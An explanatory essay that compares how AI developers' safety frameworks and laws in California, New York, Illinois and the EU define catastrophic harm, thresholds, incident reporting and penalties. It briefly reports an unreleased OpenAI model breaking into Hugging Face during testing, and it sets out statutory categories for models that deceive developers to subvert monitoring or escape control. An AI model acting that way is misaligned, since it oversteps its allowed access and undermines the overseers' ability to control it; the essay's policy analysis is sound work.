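# How frontier AI developers' safety frameworks define severe harm, compared with statutes

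## What a definition of severe harm does

An AI developer's safety framework sets out how the developer identifies, measures and limits the gravest risks of its most capable models. To write one, the developer has to decide how bad an outcome must be to count as grave. A footnote in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets much lower thresholds, covering risks of more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. The act's full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws.

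The Preparedness Framework and SB 53 both bind OpenAI, but the company adopted the framework voluntarily and can rewrite it. OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework in August 2026, after one of its unreleased models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and California's Attorney General can sue a developer that violates it.

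### Frontier models and safety frameworks

"Frontier model" is a loose term for the most capable general-purpose AI models. SB 53 defines it as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A foundation model is one that is trained on a broad data set and can be adapted to many different tasks. The statute places its heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which has no such threshold, applies to every frontier model that the company plans to deploy externally, and to agents for internal use if they substantially advance capabilities.

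METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September, before any of the laws that now define catastrophic harm from AI existed. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish similar frameworks, and METR counted twelve published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Legislators then borrowed from the companies. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund write that these frameworks helped lay the foundations for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. California's legislators acknowledged this in the findings that open SB 53, writing that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry practice,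 but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public.

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for this purpose, describing its Preparedness Framework as the "foundation" from which the new document takes the relevant parts (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic likewise has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. A company can therefore have both a voluntary framework and one written to satisfy a law, and the two need not define harm in the same way.

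### The parts of a severity definition

The severity threshold is the amount of harm above which an outcome counts as severe or catastrophic. People usually quote it as two numbers, one for casualties and one for dollars. A full definition has seven parts: how many people must be harmed, whether injuries count as well as deaths, how large the dollar loss must be, what kinds of loss count toward that dollar amount, whether all the harm must come from one incident, how much the model must have contributed, and how likely the outcome must be.

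A definition can give an exact number of people, as SB 53 does, or a rough order of magnitude, as OpenAI does with "thousands". It can also give no number, as in OpenAI's first version, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which referred only to "many individuals". Whether injuries count can matter as much as the number. A chemical release that killed ten people and put sixty in intensive care would exceed a threshold of 50 dead or seriously injured but fall far below a threshold of 50 dead. SB 53 counts both deaths and serious injuries, while the passage in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework that repeats the figure of 50 mentions only "fatalities".

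Financial losses are similarly hard to classify. Suppose an attack freezes a country's card payments for a week without breaking anything. Shops lose billions in sales, all of which is economic damage in OpenAI's sense. A court would have to decide whether it is also damage to property, or loss of property, under SB 53. The statute covers both tangible and intangible property but expressly excludes a fall in the value of shares, which could be enormous. A California Assembly committee analysis describes an earlier version of the bill that used 100 people instead of 50 and "damage to rights in money or property" instead of damage to property.

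SB 53 also requires the harm to arise from a single incident. If a model helps a thousand unconnected fraudsters steal $2 million each, the victims lose $2 billion in total, but no single theft approaches the threshold. OpenAI's footnote has no single-incident condition. However, the Preparedness Framework's criteria for the capabilities OpenAI tracks most closely include a related requirement that the harm be immediate or have no feasible remedy. These criteria exclude slow, diffuse damage that society could repair.

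A definition of severe harm also sets how much a model must contribute to the harm, because a model is rarely the only cause. Somebody has to use it and usually needs other tools too. Under SB 53, the model must "materially contribute", and a risk does not count if it comes from information that is publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the outcome is "net new" compared with a world without frontier AI, meaning that the same actor could not bring it about at the same scale or cost with the tools of, for example, 2021. New York's legislators considered the RAISE bill, which required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes this as a narrower standard than California's.

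Likelihood is the vaguest part of these definitions. SB 53 covers a "foreseeable and material risk", and OpenAI asks for a "plausible" threat model with an identifiable causal pathway. Neither gives a percentage, so whether a one-in-ten or a one-in-a-million chance of disaster qualifies depends on who is judging. Because likelihood also limits what a definition covers, a threshold of 50 deaths that applies only to probable outcomes could cover fewer risks than a threshold of thousands that applies to any plausible outcome. SB 53 further limits its definition to harm caused in certain ways, such as through expert-level help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack that no human supervises.

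### From a harm to a test

All seven parts concern an event in the world that has not yet happened when a developer has to decide whether to release a model. Developers therefore work with capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger safeguards. OpenAI has two such levels, High and Critical. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and defines them, in a passage quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, as the minimal set of capabilities a model needs to cause severe harm along a foreseeable path. METR found capability thresholds of some kind in nine of the twelve policies.

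OpenAI's handling of biological weapons shows how a developer gets from a severity threshold to a capability threshold. An attack with a dangerous pathogen could kill people on the scale that OpenAI calls severe. In OpenAI's threat model, an AI model gives people with a basic technical background the expertise they lack to make a known pathogen, and terror attacks become more likely and more frequent. A model therefore reaches the High capability threshold if it can give such novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021.

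OpenAI's staff can then test for the ability. Domain experts have developed evaluations for five stages of making and using a weapon, which OpenAI calls ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Some questions cover troubleshooting laboratory processes, while other tests check whether the model can work directly with tools, for instance to order precursor materials online. The automated tests have preset score levels that indicate the model may have crossed the threshold, and OpenAI can add expert interviews or wet-lab studies. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across OpenAI, weighs the results with any other evidence. If the group finds that the model has crossed the High threshold, the framework requires protections against misuse before external release, together with stronger security controls.

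The casualty figure helped developers decide to include biological weapons in the framework, but tests of a model produce scores on tasks such as laboratory troubleshooting, not numbers of deaths. Only the scenario, which rests on expert judgement, connects those scores to the casualty figure.

OpenAI's two documents give some evidence that the definition of severe harm is only loosely connected to the capability thresholds. The Frontier Governance Framework uses a figure of 50 fatalities, while the Preparedness Framework uses thousands of deaths or grave injuries. Although the first figure is at least forty times lower, the Frontier Governance Framework's upper two tiers for biological and cyber risks repeat the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical definitions almost word for word. OpenAI most likely reused what it already had. The overlap is good evidence that the number has not mattered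 at OpenAI so far, but it does little to show that the number could never matter, because a team that started afresh from 50 deaths might well have arrived at more sensitive tests.

OpenAI followed this pattern on 1 September 2026, when it placed its Astra model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the first model it had put there. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* bases the decision on the model's ability, given suitable tools and access, to find previously unknown security holes and work out how to exploit them in many systems with strong defences, without a human directing each step.

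Severity is considered once more near the end of the process, when OpenAI assesses residual risk, the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Under the Preparedness Framework, the staff who propose safeguards must assess the residual risk of severe harm, and the Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" it. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says that it considers both the scale and the probability of harm at this stage, and that it currently estimates them for scenarios involving weapons, cyber and loss-of-control risks. Residual risk must stay within "acceptable levels", which the company does not quantify.

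### Scope, duty and penalty

One use of a definition of severe harm is to set which risks a document covers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework used to include persuasion, the ability of a model to change people's beliefs, as a risk category. OpenAI removed it in April 2025 because, it said, such risks did not fit the framework's criteria, which rest on its definition of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would instead use its terms of service to restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and would monitor for violations after release. The definition, a footnote that refers to thousands of deaths, is thus part of the reason the framework has no capability threshold for persuasion that could hold up a new model's release. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which also has to satisfy European rules, includes "harmful manipulation", but there too OpenAI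 prefers monitoring after release to evaluations before it.

A definition of severe harm can also trigger a duty. Under SB 53, harm resulting from a catastrophic risk is a "critical safety incident", which the developer must report to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The threshold of 50 people limits reporting less than it seems to, because the statute also lists critical safety incidents with a far lower threshold. For example, a developer that loses control of a frontier model must file a report if even one person suffers bodily injury as a result.

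The appropriate threshold for severe harm depends on what the definition is used for. OpenAI says its high threshold is meant to give the most severe risks attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers lesser harms. Such a threshold is reasonable for directing a company's research and testing, but it would work poorly for a reporting duty. A state government would almost certainly know about thousands of deaths without a company's report, although it might need the report to learn that an AI model was involved.

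A definition can also affect when a developer owes a penalty, though in California's SB 53 it does so only indirectly. The statute sets civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish or transmit a required document, making a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, failing to report an incident, or failing to comply with one's own frontier AI framework. The casualty figure helps determine which risks the framework must address and which statements and incidents the rules cover. A developer can therefore owe a penalty when nobody has been hurt, and can owe nothing under SB 53 after a catastrophe if it followed its framework and filed its report on time. OpenAI has named its Frontier Governance Framework, which sets the threshold at 50 fatalities, as its frontier AI framework under SB 53, rather than its Preparedness Framework, which sets the threshold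 in the thousands.

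## California: from SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature has passed two bills that set numerical thresholds for AI catastrophe. It passed SB 1047 in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, introduced SB 53 in 2025, and Newsom signed it on 29 September. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's briefing, describes SB 1047 as the stricter bill, but the severity thresholds do not clearly fit that description. The dollar threshold doubled from $500 million to $1 billion, while the casualty threshold changed from an undefined "mass casualties" to 100 people and then to 50.

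### SB 1047 and "critical harm"

SB 1047 used the term "critical harm". The text that went to the governor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), has four versions of it:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that the model carries out or gives precise instructions for
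- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity

The bill's definitions do not include "mass casualties". A developer would have had to guess whether thirty deaths or thirty injuries were enough, and the catch-all at the end would have let a court add harms that the bill did not name. An earlier draft, which appears in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047*, used "mass casualties" only for weapons. For cyberattacks and crimes by autonomous models, it used only a dollar threshold, also $500 million. That test was broader than the one that replaced it because it did not limit "damage" to property. The threshold would have risen with consumer prices every year from 2026.

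The definition mattered more in SB 1047 than it does in SB 53, because SB 1047 used it to set the scope of a prohibition. A developer could not release a model, or use it for anything beyond training and evaluation, if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Before training began, the developer needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down. If a violation injured someone or created an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the model's training compute cost, or up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. The bill covered a newly trained model only if its training compute cost more than $100 million, so the maximum penalty for a first violation involving such a model would have been more than $10 million.

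The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July 2025, reprints much of Newsom's message vetoing SB 1047. He objected that the bill selected models by cost and scale, so smaller and more dangerous ones might escape, and that it applied stringent standards to even the basic functions of a large system. He also wanted a law based on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe. The reprinted passages contain no objection to the bill's harm thresholds of "mass casualties" and $500 million.

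After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report from a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. They published it in June 2025. The committee quotes their advice to focus on marginal risk, meaning the danger that foundation models add to what society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines. It presents SB 53's definition as an application of that advice. Marginal risk can explain why the definition mentions expert-level help with weapons, but no numerical threshold can be derived from it, and the passage the committee quotes beside the definition contains no casualty figure.

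### How 100 became 50

In July 2025, the figures in SB 53 were still 100 people and $1 billion. The committee's July analysis gives one reason, that a high threshold captures "only the most dire situations". This supports a high threshold, but it does not explain why the figure was 100 people rather than 50 or 500, or why the dollar figure was now twice SB 1047's.

By 5 September the casualty figure had been halved to 50. A second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection prepared for a hearing on 11 September, lists thirteen ways in which amendments had narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. The list doesn't include the lower casualty figure, presumably because that change widens the bill. The analysis gives no reason for the change elsewhere, and it omits the July sentence about dire situations.

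Two rounds of amendments weakened the bill, one by 29 August and another by 5 September, according to the San Francisco Public Press article *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. Wiener's communications director told the paper that the changes came out of discussions involving the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Wiener could not recall many of the details. When the paper asked his staff for the reasons, a spokesperson said they were "unable to answer these questions". Adam Billen, who spoke for the bill at a hearing that CalMatters transcribed, likewise said the final round resulted from negotiations with the governor's administration and stakeholders. The lower figure may have been a concession to the bill's supporters in return for the narrowing elsewhere, but this is a guess.

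The change to the number of people was the only one that clearly broadened the harm definition between July and September. Most of the rest of the definition became narrower.

| | SB 1047 as passed (August 2024) | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | "Mass casualties", undefined | More than 100 dead or seriously injured | More than 50 dead or seriously injured |
| Money | At least $500 million of damage, rising with inflation | More than $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property |
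| Events that count together | A series of cyberattacks | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
| Cyberattacks | On critical infrastructure, by the model or with its precise instructions | Any that the model conducts or assists | Only those without meaningful human oversight |
| Catch-all for comparable harms | Yes | No | No |
| Releasing a model that poses the risk | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published explanation | Allowed |

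The Senate accepted the final version on 13 September by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

### The enacted definition, phrase by phrase

The enacted text, which AGORA reproduces, begins its definition of catastrophic risk with "a foreseeable and material risk", so the term can apply to a model that has never hurt anyone. The act does not define "foreseeable" or "material". In ordinary legal usage, a foreseeable risk is one that a reasonable person in the same position could have anticipated, so a developer probably could not escape the definition by choosing not to look for risks. The risk must come from the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. "Storage" covers a model that thieves might copy from a company's servers, and "use" covers one that the company keeps for its own staff.

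Under SB 53, the model must "materially contribute" to the harm, whereas under SB 1047 it had to cause or materially enable the harm. Enabling something usually means making it possible, while a contribution can be one cause among several, so SB 53's wording looks slightly easier to satisfy. The harm still does not count if the model is only one component in a larger piece of software and adds nothing of substance to the damage.

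"More than 50 people" means at least 51, and on the natural reading deaths and serious injuries are added together, so twenty deaths and thirty-one serious injuries would be enough. Summaries often get this wrong. Future of Privacy Forum gives the figure as "50 or more people", which is one person too low. Johnson's *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* also uses "50 or more" and omits the word "serious", which is a larger error because an attack that sent sixty people to hospital for an afternoon would then qualify. The committee's September synopsis has "more than 50 deaths", which leaves out injuries. The act does not define "serious injury", so some cases will be borderline even under the correct wording.

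The dollar test counts only property, so it is narrower than the "$1 billion in damages" in Future of Privacy Forum's summary, although it covers intangible property, which presumably includes data and trade secrets. The test excludes lost share value. If an attack destroyed $600 million worth of a listed company's equipment and records, and its shares lost $5 billion in value as a result, only the $600 million would count and the event would fall short of the threshold. Meeting either the dollar test or the casualty test is enough, but harms under the two cannot be combined, so an attack that seriously injures forty people and destroys $900 million of property meets neither.

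Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 does not adjust its $1 billion threshold for inflation. At 3 percent annual inflation, $1 billion would be worth about $740 million in today's money after ten years, so the threshold will gradually cover smaller losses.

The act does not define "a single incident". Suppose a model used the same method to break into forty companies over two months and destroyed $30 million of property at each. The July draft would almost certainly have treated this as one "course of conduct" and added the losses together, to $1.2 billion. Under the enacted wording, the developer could argue that these were forty incidents, none of them close to $1 billion. The Attorney General could reply that they were one campaign by one model. The deletion of "scheme, or course of conduct" helps the developer's argument.

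The incident must also involve a frontier model doing one of three things. The first is providing expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is acting with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The third is evading the control of its developer or user.

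This list excludes more than the figures do. If a criminal directs a model step by step through an attack on a power grid, the cyberattack item does not cover the attack, however many people die, because a human is supervising the model. The July draft covered a model that assisted in a cyberattack. It also covered serious and violent felonies in general, which in California include arson, a crime not on the enacted list. The enacted list would normally also exclude a chatbot that gave thousands of patients the wrong dose of a drug, and SB 53 has no catch-all provision to cover such a case.

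SB 53 requires both a listed act and a foreseeable and material risk that the act leads to harm above one of the casualty or dollar thresholds. The Future of Privacy Forum instead presents the listed acts as alternatives to those thresholds, so that a model able to evade its developer's control would pose a catastrophic risk whether or not anyone could be hurt.

### What the definition triggers

SB 53 places duties on two groups. A frontier developer has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, or has started training one and intends to exceed that amount. A large frontier developer also had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. The committee's amendments in July had set the revenue threshold at $100 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the increase among the concessions to opponents.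 The experts' June report had cautioned against developer-level thresholds of this kind. Three trade groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, made the same point in a joint letter, which cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with an influential model.

Every frontier developer must publish a basic report when it releases a new model, with details such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. Large developers must also publish and follow a framework covering ten topics set out in the act, including cybersecurity and the use of outside assessors. One topic is how the developer defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to tell whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

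The legislature chose the amount of harm, and each company chooses which capabilities it treats as warning signs of that harm. The committee wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. In its July analysis, it expected outside experts to hold companies to account, because they could test a model against a company's published thresholds and check what the company had reported. This works only if the thresholds are specific enough to test. Even then, outsiders can more easily show that a company misapplied its threshold than that it chose the wrong one.

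SB 53 does not prohibit a developer from releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk. The July draft required a developer whose release would pose such a risk to publish its reasons for going ahead and describe how it had decided, but the enacted version dropped this requirement. A large developer must review its risk assessments and mitigations when deciding whether to release a model, and must publish summaries of the assessments and their results no later than release. The act leaves existing legal duties in place, so a victim could presumably sue for negligence.

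A developer can, however, bind itself through its framework. If the framework promises not to release a model above some threshold without certain safeguards, releasing one anyway violates SB 53 because the developer has failed to comply with its framework. The act therefore restricts releases to the extent that the developer has promised to restrict them, which gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague. A developer can also change its promises, provided that it publishes any material modification, with a justification, within 30 days. The act doesn't require a regulator to approve the new version.

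The rules on false statements are harder for developers to avoid through the wording of their frameworks. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The late amendments exempted statements from both rules if they were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. The July draft would have made those assessments public.

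Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. That is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold, and a draft shortly before the final one set the maximum at $10 million. The act does not say how to count violations, so the total for a long-running breach is hard to predict. The penalty section mentions only large frontier developers. Smaller ones must report incidents and tell the truth about catastrophic risk, but they face no civil penalty under that section for failing to.

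The trade groups made the opposite complaint in their joint letter, that $1 million is excessive for "a possible paperwork error". They asked unsuccessfully for at least 60 days to correct a mistake before facing a penalty. But the act ties the amount to the severity of the violation, so a minor error is unlikely to draw the maximum.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk a second time, in a chapter of the Labor Code that protects whistleblowers. This definition uses the same figures but covers all foundation models, including those below the compute threshold. An employee of a frontier developer who works on the risk of critical safety incidents can therefore report a grave danger from one of the company's smaller models, even though its safety framework has to cover only frontier models. To be protected from retaliation, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has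 broken the act, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk.

### Critical safety incidents

An incident is reportable under SB 53 if it belongs to one of four kinds:

- **Compromised weights:** somebody accesses, modifies or exfiltrates a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results. Weights are the numerical parameters that a model acquires in training.
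- **Realised catastrophe:** a catastrophic risk materialises and harm results.
- **Loss of control:** the loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception of the developer:** a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and only if the manner of it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

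The thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion apply directly only to a catastrophe that has occurred. If model weights are compromised or control of a model is lost, one injured person is enough. If a model deceives its developer, no injury is required, but somebody has to judge whether the model's conduct shows a materially higher risk of harm above the thresholds. The developer will usually be the first to make that judgement.

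In July the bill's categories of reportable incidents were much wider. Theft of the weights was reportable even if no one was harmed, as was any deception of the developer outside a suitable test. Loss of control was reportable if it damaged property. The committee's September analysis describes the change as limiting certain categories to incidents "that actually result in harm". Under SB 53, a foreign intelligence service could copy the weights of even the most capable model, and the developer would have nothing to report to California until someone was hurt. The whistleblower chapter is a little broader because its list of incidents still includes compromised weights that lead only to property damage.

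SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report any listed event that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, including the escape of a model's weights. SB 53 sets reporting deadlines of 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency. The trade groups objected that a company may not know all the facts within 15 days. SB 53 partly addresses this by letting developers file amended reports.

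Members of the public can also report incidents. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review those from the public. California's public records law does not apply to developers' reports, so outsiders will learn about them mainly from the office's anonymised annual summaries, which begin on 1 January 2027.

### Whether the thresholds are too low or too high

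No one disputed the figures in the letters the committee printed in September. Anthropic, writing in support, referred loosely to "a mass casualty incident or substantial monetary damages". It praised the bill for relying on disclosure and warned that without it, companies with more powerful models might have growing incentives to cut back their safety programmes. The trade groups argued about who should be covered, trade secrets and penalties. Still, there is a reasonable case against the figures from either side.

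Someone who thinks the thresholds are too low can point out that a train crash or a hotel fire may kill or seriously injure 51 people, and nobody writes a special statute for technologies that could contribute to such an event. If a framework has to cover every scenario that might reach 51 casualties, the few experts on catastrophic risk will have less time for the pandemic that might kill millions. A low threshold also brings more of a company's public statements under the false-statement rule, so its lawyers might advise it to say less.

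The closed list addresses much of this concern, because train crashes and hotel fires count only if a model helped with a weapon, acted without supervision to commit a crime or attack a computer system, or escaped control. A low threshold also does not stop anyone from releasing a model. It mainly requires more assessment and disclosure, and a developer can still give most of its attention to the largest scenarios because the act does not prescribe how to divide its effort.

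The opposite complaint, that the figures are too high, is strongest for incident reports. The experts' June report argued that governments learn from "near misses" in other fields and could do the same with AI. Under SB 53, a developer would not have to report an unsupervised cyberattack by its model that destroyed $800 million of property, provided nobody was hurt and the model did not deceive the developer. SB 1047's $500 million figure would have covered that attack if the target was critical infrastructure. An office will read a handful of grave reports more carefully than thousands of minor ones, which is a reason to exclude trivial malfunctions. But unsupervised attacks that cost hundreds of millions of dollars should be rare enough to report one by one.

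For the framework, the choice between 50 and 100 probably matters very little, because a developer assesses a risk before anything has happened and a given capability could lead to a range of tolls. If a model can guide a novice through making and releasing a nerve agent, nobody can say in advance that the attack would injure 80 people rather than 120. Raising the threshold from 50 to thousands matters more, because many plausible chemical attacks would exceed 50 but fall well short of thousands. After a catastrophe, people can count the toll, and the exact threshold may decide whether the developer has to report it.

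Changing the figures would take a new act. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This review does not have to cover the definition of "catastrophic risk".

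## New York, Illinois, the European Union and federal proposals

New York's legislators adopted California's figure of 50 people when they amended their own act, Illinois adopted it in July 2026, and two proposals for a federal law also use it. California's legislature never published a reason for choosing that number. The European Union defined grave AI risk without using figures.

### New York: the ban that legislators removed

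New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. A plain-language overview, the *Guide to the RAISE Act*, puts the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 people killed or seriously injured, or damages of $1 billion. California's draft of SB 53 that summer used almost the same figures.

Under the RAISE Act, harm counted as critical only if it happened in one of two ways. Either someone used the model to create or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the model acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. If another person inflicted the harm, the developer was responsible only if its own activities were a substantial factor, the person's act was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and reasonable precautions could have prevented it.

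This version did forbid large developers to release a frontier model whose deployment would pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act* (2025), a law firm's briefing. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* instead describes the ban as covering models that "the developer determines" would create such a risk. A ban that depended on the developer's own finding would give companies a reason not to look for such risks. The text of the bill supports Willkie's reading, under which the state's attorney general could have argued that a risk was unreasonable whatever the company had concluded.

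Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it in the next session. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that these changes, known in New York as chapter amendments, replaced much of the text with language from California's SB 53. The amended act uses the term "catastrophic risk" instead of "critical harm" and has the same thresholds for computing power and revenue as SB 53, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and no longer includes the ban on release.

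The new definition is broader in most respects. A nerve agent attack that seriously injured 70 people would not have counted as critical harm, but it meets California's threshold of more than 50. The developer's model need only "materially contribute" to the harm, which is easier to show than that the harm was a probable consequence. Harm from a model that evades its developer's control now counts even if the model commits no crime. The definition is narrower for financial harm, because California's wording covers only damage to or loss of property from a single incident.

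The removal of the ban matters more than all of this. In the act as passed, the severity threshold determined which models a developer had to keep off the market. In the amended act, a lower threshold determines which risks a developer must describe and which incidents it must report.

New York kept some features that California lacks. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules. Those rules could define some of the terms that California left undefined, though nothing requires the office to do so. For now, the two laws are similar enough that Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* advises developers to check whether their existing frameworks and risk documents can also serve for New York. A company that has already written a framework for California has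 little reason to adopt a different definition of catastrophe for New York.

### Illinois: audits, and a shield against lawsuits

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes the act as closely tracking the definitions and thresholds of California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act. Illinois's threshold for catastrophic risk is therefore about the same as those of the other two states.

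Illinois adds an annual audit by an independent third party. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

Under the Illinois act, auditors assess developers mostly against the developers' own documents. The law firm Akerman writes that the audits will determine whether developers "are actually adhering to their stated protocols". It compares the act to federal securities law, which requires companies to disclose the facts about an investment but does not require the investment to be a good one.

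California's disclosure rules already give developers a reason to write vaguely, and the audits could strengthen it, since a vague promise is harder to break. If a framework promises to run certain biological tests before each release and to add security for any model that scores above a stated level, an auditor can ask for the test logs, compare their dates with the release date and see whether the security was in place. If the framework promises only to keep risk at an acceptable level, the auditor has almost nothing to check.

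The statutory definition could still affect the audit. Levi and colleagues say the audit covers the developer's compliance, which is broader than adherence to a protocol. The act requires a framework that addresses catastrophic risk, according to the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. An auditor who took this requirement seriously would ask whether the framework left out a scenario that could plausibly injure more than 50 people. Whether auditors will ask this won't be known before the first reports, and a company that pays its auditor would presumably prefer to be asked only whether it followed its protocol.

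A second Illinois bill, SB 3444, would instead have shielded developers from liability for "critical harms", meaning events that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or destroyed property worth $1 billion or more. Developers would have been protected if they had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports, according to Miller (2026), in *It's just a bill*, who quotes the magazine Wired. Fortune (2026) reported that the protection extended to cases in which a model materially enabled someone to make or use a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. OpenAI backed the bill. Anthropic opposed it, and one of its policy staff called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

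Raising the threshold in SB 53 would relieve developers of duties, but raising it in SB 3444 would have taken protection away from them. Oddly, a developer whose carelessness led its model to help kill 100 people would have had a defence under SB 3444, but would have faced ordinary lawsuits if 99 had died. There is a case for limiting liability for the largest disasters, because no insurer can cover them. The United States has long capped what nuclear operators owe after an accident, but that scheme also provides money for the victims, which the reported terms of SB 3444 did not.

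State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444 on 4 February 2026, and by 18 February it had moved to the Senate's committee on AI and social media, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. It was still in the Senate in April. In July, Pritzker signed a different frontier AI bill, SB 315.

### The European Union: systemic risk without a figure

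The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most advanced ones on the market. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products and services built on a model.

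The definition doesn't specify a number of deaths or a sum of money. The closest the act comes to giving a scale is in the recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, which mention a chain reaction that could affect an entire city, an entire field of activity or an entire community. The act does use a number to decide which models to cover. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

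Because the EU definition of systemic risk contains no figures, it can cover harms other than death, injury and property damage. If a widely used model gave systematically worse advice to people of one ethnic group, millions could suffer discrimination without anyone being injured or any property destroyed. This could be a systemic risk in the EU, because the definition lists fundamental rights, but not a catastrophic risk in California, New York or Illinois.

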